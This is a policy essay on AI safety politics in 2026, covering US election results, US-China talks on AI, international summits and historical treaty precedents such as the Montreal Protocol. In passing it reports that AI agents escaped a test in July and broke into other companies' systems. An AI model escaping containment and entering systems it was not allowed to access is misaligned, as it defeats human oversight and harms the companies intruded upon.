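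The industry's best-known defeat was in South Carolina's Senate race. Stan reports that groups linked to the super PAC Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas, so Graham might well have lost without the nickname. Most Republicans whom the pro-safety side supported also lost. The elections for governor are no clearer, since Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached, yet Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

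The groups' own records of success are weak evidence of their influence. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who want AI regulation, won all six of its races. But a perfect record may only show that a group picked safe seats. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts with and without AI advertising, to see whether the Democrats gained more where it ran.

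The result could change policy, whatever its cause. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators. They would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require in the Senate. He forecast a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, partly because members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. Trump, who opposes robust regulation, would still have to sign it.

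### After the summer's incidents

Most Americans already preferred caution in the surveys of 2024 and 2025, well before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Pollsters asked different questions in the autumn, so comparing those results with the earlier ones would not measure how opinion changed after the escape and the warnings that followed. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask similar groups the same question in June and in August.

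Attention probably did rise. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) says more people asked him what was going on in one week of September than in the previous ten years. This is one man's impression, and he is on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues note that AI had affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election, so even a 3% result is a large increase. But the two years between the elections also brought higher electricity bills, fears about jobs and a lot of political advertising, and the polls can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the incidents.

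After July, senators from both parties worked on AI safety bills, but none had become law by early December. The California and New York laws predate the escape. The incidents may have helped put AI safety on the Senate's agenda, but they did not lead Congress to impose any costs. However, Congress had only a few months to act, most of them during a campaign.

### What a serious accident might do

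Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a worse incident than any so far. Fox compares AI to the risky mortgage investments behind the 2008 financial crisis. A Citigroup employee warned the bank's executives for more than a year, and the investor Warren Buffett warned the public in 2003, but regulators did little until the system almost collapsed. Fox argues that politicians have little to gain from AI safety and much to lose while the public isn't paying attention. An accident could reverse that, so Whittlestone advises drafting regulations in advance to give a frightened government something sensible to adopt.

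Without such a plan, governments may act quickly on the wrong problem. Healy and Malhotra's spending figures give some evidence of this. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the government's failure to help victims, and the government responded by paying for much more relief. Relief spending rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election, but preparedness did not rise with it.

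The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to more spending on preparedness, but mostly for terrorism. Grants to fire services helped raise the total to $3.55 a person before the 2004 election. Excluding those grants, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell to 53 cents a person the year before Hurricane Katrina, about a third of what it had been four years earlier.

If AI agents shut down a hospital network, a government might behave the same way. It would probably compensate the hospitals and pay for better cybersecurity, both of which would be popular and useful. But it might do nothing about how companies train their models, even though the next accident could involve a biological weapon instead of a cyberattack.

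Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that examined whether people who had lived through natural disasters were more willing to pay for preparedness. The study found that people opposed the spending because they knew little about its advantages over relief, or were mistaken about them, and not because they lacked experience of disasters. This suggests that an accident may not be enough to change people's minds, but that campaigners could win some support beforehand by explaining the benefits of prevention.

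Waiting has further disadvantages. Fox expects companies to use the quiet period to make themselves harder to restrain, as more of the economy and the armed forces come to depend on them. The event that gets the public's attention might also be a good one. If AI produced a cheap vaccine for Alzheimer's disease, voters might demand faster progress.

An accident can improve policy only if it is serious enough to frighten voters but leaves a government able to respond. The accidents that most worry supporters of a slowdown would leave nobody able to pass a law. The July escape was mild, and five months later Congress had passed no law in response.

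## What governments have agreed with one another

While Congress failed to pass an AI safety law, President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, three times in 2026, and they discussed AI each time. Unlike a national law, an agreement between governments could ease the fear that a rival will race ahead. But as of early December 2026, none of the main agreements limited how fast anyone may develop AI.

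| Agreement | Who joined | What it asks for | How anyone checks | What governments gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation on understanding frontier risks | No checks | Nothing |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Proposals for thresholds of severe risk | No checks | Nothing |
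| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | No checks | Nothing |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation to spread the benefits of AI | No checks | Nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Talks about risks and a way to send alerts | None announced | Officials' time |
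| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China, by the American account | A human involved in major military action | None announced | Nothing known |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Members of a UN weapons convention | Draft rules on autonomous weapons within two years | Undecided | The option of refusing to start |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but each remained free to decide what to do about it. The summit's most lasting result is probably the series of expert reports that Yoshua Bengio leads.

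At the Seoul summit, governments came closest to making a promise that could hurt their own interests. Ministers agreed to prepare proposals, in time for the next summit in Paris, for thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. If governments had agreed on a common threshold, it would have been awkward for any of them to let its own company cross it, but the Paris summit ended without an agreed threshold.

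By the Paris summit, the hosts were more interested in investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China signed, so signing the statement is weak evidence of how cautious a government is.

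India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and counted more than $250 billion in pledged infrastructure investment. About three times as many governments and organisations signed its declaration as had signed the one at Bletchley. The United States signed, even though Michael Kratsios of the White House science office told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration can't require much if a government that rejects the whole idea behind it was willing to sign.

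Outside the summits, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt their national security work.

### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and Xi promised to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also discussed guardrails for AI, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on the subject.

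The visit did lead to plans for official talks on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). President Biden's officials had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

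Observers disagreed about how much the May meeting had achieved. The Fudan scholars thought it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University DigiChina forum, were more doubtful about the new channels. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

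### Washington in September

The US and China discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before Xi's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

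On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before the main meeting with China, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Yet according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes both Trump's public statements and the Chinese account, and notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

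The written result came out late on 25 September in Washington and the next day in Beijing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two nearly identical texts. Both set up a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another round in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and now calls all of it "super intelligence", or SI, even systems that are far from superhuman. The White House said China had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

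Officials left most of the practical questions open. Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. By mid-November officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The same summit produced much more precise promises about trade. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two governments kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. The AI part contained no numbers, and its only deadline was for further talks, although both governments can evidently set specific targets when they want to be held to them.

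Bessent gave more details in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would give each country some insight into the other's testing, which is a small but real concession because knowing how to find a dangerous ability in a model can also help a laboratory develop it.

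### Shenzhen in November

The third meeting took place on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and three days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Afterwards the two governments described the discussion of AI so differently that it is hard to tell what they agreed.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both took a strong interest in the subject and that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but in the remarks it reports, Trump described only a shared interest and an opinion, and did not mention any decision.

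China's official account doesn't mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI, and for AI to remain under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it reported no specific safety mechanism. The most likely explanation is that the two men had a friendly talk about guardrails and decided nothing.

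The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted a person to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and would not let AI act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control but not the armed forces, so the public evidence for a military agreement comes only from the American side. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

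The Shenzhen understanding would still be a change for the United States and China. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, both declined to sign a voluntary declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed. The understanding also appears to go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered nuclear weapons, by including other kinds of force.

How much the rule would restrict either military depends on which half of Bessent's sentence applies. If a human has to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, the Pentagon would have to give up drones that choose their own targets after an enemy jams their radio link. These are among the most useful things a new Autonomous Warfare Command could buy. If the rule covers only major military action, it forbids something hardly any general wants to do. A Pentagon directive from 2023 already required "appropriate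 levels of human judgment over the use of force". A promise not to let software start a war is worth having, but both armies would probably have avoided that without one.

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is fairly direct evidence that the official who announced the agreement did not expect the United States to lose any advantage by it.

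Checking compliance would also be difficult. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but they can't show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds along with 50 others.

### What each leader's position costs

Xi sounds much more cautious about AI than Trump. In Washington, Xi said that China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts his remarks with Trump's case for unfettered development. Xi had already called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

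Xi gives up very little by making these calls. The Chinese state already insists on controlling what its companies' AI tells the public, and no government wants to lose control of AI. Coordination would also suit China because it is behind, so it has less to lose from a joint slowdown and might use one to catch up. Xi told Trump that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls. Calling for common rules also makes China look responsible to its 28 new partners.

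These speeches are weak evidence that the Chinese government is truly frightened of AI, because it would probably also make them if it only wanted more chips and international support. Xi would be giving something up if he offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres or to limit the training of Chinese models. He made neither offer in his published remarks at the two autumn summits.

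Trump's opposition to global regulation protects things he values, including the investment boom and the American lead, but it also has drawbacks. Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, and Trump lost both houses of Congress while holding the opposite view. He may also be missing an opportunity. An agreed limit with China would be most valuable to the United States while it is ahead, because both countries would then slow down with the American lead intact, whereas a limit agreed after China catches up would preserve a tie.

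Trump's remark about minimum guardrails is slightly better evidence of a change of mind than anything Xi said, because caution doesn't fit Trump's usual message. But it was only a remark, and on the same day he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed robust regulation.

The two statements are partly compatible. Trump objects most strongly to global rules, which would give many countries a say over American companies. An arrangement with China alone would involve only the one rival he worries about. For frontier AI, this might be enough to begin with, since nearly all the leading companies are in the United States and China.

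### The decision in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a larger group of governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a November 2026 article in The Science Diplomat. Diplomats had been discussing the subject there for 13 years. Experts now have two years to write a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding.

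The United States had proposed a slower process that would take five years and end in a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so either country could have blocked the decision to negotiate. Neither did, which was a larger concession than any government made at the AI summits, though both can still reject the finished text.

Governments can also weaken an agreement while experts are drafting it. In talks on autonomous weapons, for example, China has argued for banning only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Few armies want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would leave almost every planned system untouched. A definition that covered drones able to find and kill a person without further orders would require the leading military powers to give up much more.

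The timetable is also a problem. The experts' text is due in late 2028, about a year after the Pentagon plans to open its Autonomous Warfare Command. By then, several armies may have built their tactics around the weapons the rules are supposed to limit.

### Free gestures or first steps

A sceptic would say that governments signed all of these agreements because they could do so without changing anything, and that they were precise only about trade. Competition remains the main obstacle to stronger agreements. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but that their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

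Game theory also supports the sceptic. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate may carry no information even in an assurance game, where both sides would like to cooperate. In the earlier invented example of two rival states, where one state racing alone creates an 8% risk of catastrophe, a state that races expects −20 if its rival holds back and −100 if both race. Even a state that intends to race would therefore like its rival to hold back, and would promise restraint to bring that about. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

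Others see the talks as the usual first step toward demanding commitments, because officials need to know whom to call and agree on what their terms mean. Some analysts told ABC News that modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but argue for regular contact before an emergency. The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, before the large arms treaties.

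That precedent proves less than it seems to. Imagine 100 pairs of rival states, ten of which eventually reach a costly agreement. All ten started with a hotline or a dialogue, but so did 60 of the pairs that never agreed on anything. Of the 70 pairs that set up a channel, only ten, or 14%, went on to a costly agreement, compared with 10% of all pairs. So a channel can be the usual first step towards a serious treaty and still make one only slightly more likely. (The real proportions are anyone's guess.)

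AI diplomacy has a short and mixed record. The shared language agreed at Bletchley led to a promise of thresholds at Seoul, but then governments lost interest. Biden's dialogue with China stopped after one round, and Trump's officials had to start again two years later. But if Bessent is right about Shenzhen, the understanding on nuclear weapons survived a change of president and was expanded.

A working incident channel could also give rival governments a better reason to trust each other than promises or speeches, once they had exchanged several honest alerts. If one had existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems, the US government could have warned Beijing that an unreleased American model could do this. The warning would have been embarrassing and would have revealed a capability, but it might also have helped Chinese companies protect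 themselves. A government that sent such a warning would be giving something up for safety, and its rival could later check whether the warning was true.

The channel could just as easily leave the two governments more suspicious than before, if each reported only what the other had already read in the newspapers or kept quiet about an incident that later came to light.

Trump and Xi should soon have another chance to fill in the details. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda, with a meeting between the two leaders as the main attraction. AsiaOne lists two items left over from Shenzhen, the tariff cuts and the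 trade truce.

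## When states gave up advantage in the past

Governments have given up very little in their agreements on AI, but in other fields they have given up whole industries and classes of weapons. The table compares five attempts, not all of which succeeded.

| Case | What states gave up | Price | Who gained at home | How others could check | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | About $21 billion for the US | Makers of substitutes | Production and trade figures | Yes, and members tightened it |
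| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | Part of rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions | About $325 billion for the US, had it joined | Sellers of spare emission permits | National emissions reports | The US never joined and Canada left |
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | Germ weapons | Little, in the US government's view | A president under attack over Vietnam | No inspections | The US kept its word and the Soviet Union cheated |
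| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing, though the US offered its atomic monopoly | None | Nobody | International ownership and inspection (proposed) | It never began |
| US–Soviet missile limits, from 1972 | Some missiles and missile defences | Weapons each side could spare | Taxpayers | Satellites, and later inspectors | For decades, until the last treaty expired in February 2026 |

### Two treaties and their price

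Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members decided to phase them out completely. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level.

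In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses estimates from the time to attribute the difference to what each treaty offered Americans.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all members complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefits if the US acted alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |

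The Montreal Protocol cost about half a percent of one year's American GDP, and its benefits were 170 times as large. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer, which the Environmental Protection Agency expected to kill more than five million extra people by 2165 if governments did nothing. Ronald Reagan's officials disagreed about the treaty until his economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed even the industry's estimate of the cost. The advisers gave weight to future generations, though only American ones, by counting deaths so far ahead.

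The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. It therefore faced no prisoner's dilemma and gave up almost nothing by joining the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's success is good evidence that governments will adopt a cheap measure against a serious danger, but not that they will accept a large loss.

The Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States about 27 times what the country stood to gain. According to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it didn't limit emissions from China and India. Months before the treaty was finished, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

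Other governments were not much more generous. Russia's limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but it already emitted 30% less than that, so it had permits to sell. Britain, a leading supporter of climate action, had resisted controls on CFCs in the 1980s, when the British chemical company ICI was exporting them.

Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases, and the estimates for Kyoto depend heavily on how much weight an economist gives to the distant future. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that the comparison underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. A government could ban CFCs without affecting most of the economy, but it could not do the same with fossil fuels.

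### Why treaties attract few members

There is no world government to punish a state that breaks a treaty or refuses to join one. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by joining and complying than by leaving.

Suppose each of ten countries can take a precaution that costs it $2.5 billion and saves every one of the ten $1 billion (the numbers are invented). Treaty members decide together, and they stop taking precautions if these cost the group more than they save it. With three members, each spends $2.5 billion and saves $3 billion. If one left, the other two would save only $2 billion each, less than they spend, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its net gain of $0.5 billion. All three therefore stay. But a fourth country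 gains $3 billion by staying out and would gain only $1.5 billion, after costs, by joining, so the treaty never grows beyond three members.

The next table changes how much each precaution saves.

| Saving to each country from one precaution | Members the treaty can keep | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 billion | 10 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
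| $1 billion | 3 | $22.5 billion | $75 billion |
| $2 billion | 2 | $35 billion | $175 billion |

All ten countries join the treaty when there is hardly anything to gain. Fewer join as precautions become more valuable. Members stay because they expect the others to stop taking precautions if one country leaves. Nobody believes that threat when the precautions are very valuable, because the others would be foolish to stop. Barrett calls it a "depressing result" that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good.

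An agreement can attract many signatures while requiring very little of each signatory, as the Delhi declaration on AI did with nearly 90 countries and organisations. States also have an excellent record of keeping their treaties, but one explanation is that they sign only what they would have willingly done anyway.

The number of countries matters too. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concluded that only a "small" number of countries can cooperate fully, but that three may be too many or 200 few enough, depending on the problem.

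### How Montreal rewarded joining

The Montreal Protocol's members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose that in the example with $1 billion savings, an outsider loses $400 million for each member that refuses to trade with it. If three other countries have joined, a country does better outside, with $1.8 billion instead of $1.5 billion. If four have joined, it does slightly better inside, with $2.5 billion instead of $2.4 billion. If all nine others have joined, it gets $7.5 billion inside and $5.4 billion outside.

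The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members turned joining into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join only if enough others do. The negotiators still had to get enough countries to join, so they delayed the protocol's start until countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why the CFC treaty's threat was credible. Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have harmed the members' companies and undone the treaty's cuts. The members never had to use the ban against an outsider. When Russia threatened to miss its targets, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Russia gave way.

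Poorer countries needed a different incentive. They used few CFCs, but their use was growing, and India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of CFCs. In the example, a poor country might value each precaution at only $100 million. If it joined the other nine, it would be $1.5 billion worse off than with no treaty, but it would still join because the trade ban would make staying out even worse. A payment covering the cost of its precaution would instead leave it $1 billion better off than with no treaty.

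The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks such payments do little on their own, because something also has to make the rich countries keep paying. But the payments made it fair to threaten countries that had done little to cause the problem.

Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country's next limit required its consent, so it could insist on a looser one that cancelled the penalty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6% and was about 30 percentage points over its target in 2005. It announced its withdrawal in 2011. All the countries that stayed in eventually met their limits, some by buying permits or credits from others.

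### Germ weapons, atomic bombs and missiles

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks within a few years. American officials thought that biological weapons were unreliable in battle, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. Nixon was also facing protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

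The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Many of the programme's leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

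The United States did not resume its own programme in response to the Soviet violations. It had given up germ weapons because it thought it was better off without them, and that remained true whatever the Soviet Union did. The same reasoning could support an AI precaution that protects a country from its own systems.

The Baruch Plan would have required a much larger sacrifice. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The plan adapted an earlier American report. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto.

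The two sides could not agree on who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific weeks after presenting the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

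Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They also find it significant that such a radical idea became official policy at all, with support from sceptics as well as idealists. Some of that support was cynical, though, and a government gives up little by making an offer it expects its rival to refuse.

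The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on missile limits once each had enough missiles to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. In 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and strictly limited missile defences. Because the agreement did not limit warheads, both sides put more warheads on each missile. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, acknowledges that these early agreements did not shrink existing arsenals but says they prepared the way for treaties that did. Under one such treaty, signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories.

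Satellites can easily spot missiles and their silos, but not a vat of anthrax. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar in Siberia that broke the limits on missile defence, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. But good evidence of a violation doesn't always save a treaty. The United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

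### Whether the five cases are typical

People who look for lessons in past treaties usually start with the ones that governments signed. They may never hear of a proposal that a minister rejected in private because it meant giving up too much. This makes restraint look more common than it was, and the signed treaties probably required states to give up unusually little.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. States began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. Governments also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

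Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need checking. A government that drops an aircraft because it would be too heavy to fly has not put safety before advantage, so the reasons matter as much as the number of cases. Maas accepts that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some cases, but finds a few in which worries about risk, treaty obligations or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

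### How AI compares with the successes

The successful agreements shared some features. Their members sacrificed little, and in the case of CFCs less than anyone had expected. States had substitutes for what they gave up, outsiders could check most of the important conduct, and a few countries could settle the terms. With CFCs, domestic companies also stood to profit.

American officials currently see slowing AI as expensive. Losing the AI boom's present boost to GDP for one year would reduce US output by about 0.6%, roughly the total cost of the Montreal Protocol. But officials expect far larger gains later, and the economy increasingly depends on AI, so AI is becoming more like fossil fuels than like CFCs. The Senate objected that the Kyoto Protocol would hurt Americans without binding China, and this is also a common objection to slowing AI.

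The benefits of restraint could still be enormous. On Jones's baseline numbers, even very expensive precautions are worth having. However, officials had a much firmer estimate of the harm from ozone loss. In 1971 a researcher calculated that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause about 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The public also had a vivid image in the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985. But governments signed the treaty before an expert panel had confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole.

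A substitute for frontier AI would have to do most of the same work with less danger. Older or more specialised models might meet the needs of many businesses, which would make a limit on new models easier to bear, but they would not satisfy a defence ministry that wants the best system in the world. The United States could give up germ weapons partly because it still had nuclear ones, but it has no other technology that would make up for falling behind in AI.

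Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than a ban on biological weapons. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, as they did when Epoch AI found one in Inner Mongolia, but they can't show whether it is being used to train a dangerous new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could learn more, but they might also see commercial and military secrets.

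The most encouraging feature of AI is that few countries lead in it. Barrett explains that two countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain cooperation by responding in kind to each other's conduct. With three or more, a treaty can fail because the others may prefer to renegotiate with a country that cheats rather than punish it. The United States and China have nearly all the frontier companies, but that may not last, because the best downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones.

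Some AI companies would also benefit from restraint, as the chemical companies did. DuPont supported international limits from 1986, when it was making progress on substitutes, and it wanted as many countries as possible to join so that rivals could not keep making CFCs elsewhere. The AI companies that asked for a common limit in September have a similar interest in binding their competitors. But DuPont could sell substitutes in place of CFCs, while a company that delays a new AI model has only its older ones to sell.

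The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and a country could escape the ban by joining. The United States has a partly similar tool in advanced chips, which it can withhold from other countries. But China can't escape the chip restrictions by slowing its AI development, so they give it no reason to hold back unless Washington offers to lift some of them in return. Proposals modelled on the protocol include such an offer.

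### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways AI differs from the early atomic bomb. Governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and will probably keep doing so whatever governments do. In the 1940s atomic energy had no established civilian market, so a ban would have put hardly anyone out of business. AI already earns money in many industries, so controls would affect far more people.

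Additional nuclear weapons don't add much security once a country can survive an attack and strike back. A country with 2,000 secure warheads can forgo another 500 without much worry. AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful, so each side would find it harder to decide that it had enough.

Most of the features that Maas associates with past restraint are also weak or missing for AI. They include a long period of development without profitable products, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public dislike of it. Public dislike of AI has grown since he wrote in 2022. Most American voters now expect it to do more harm than good, and local votes against data centres suggest that some of them will act on that view.

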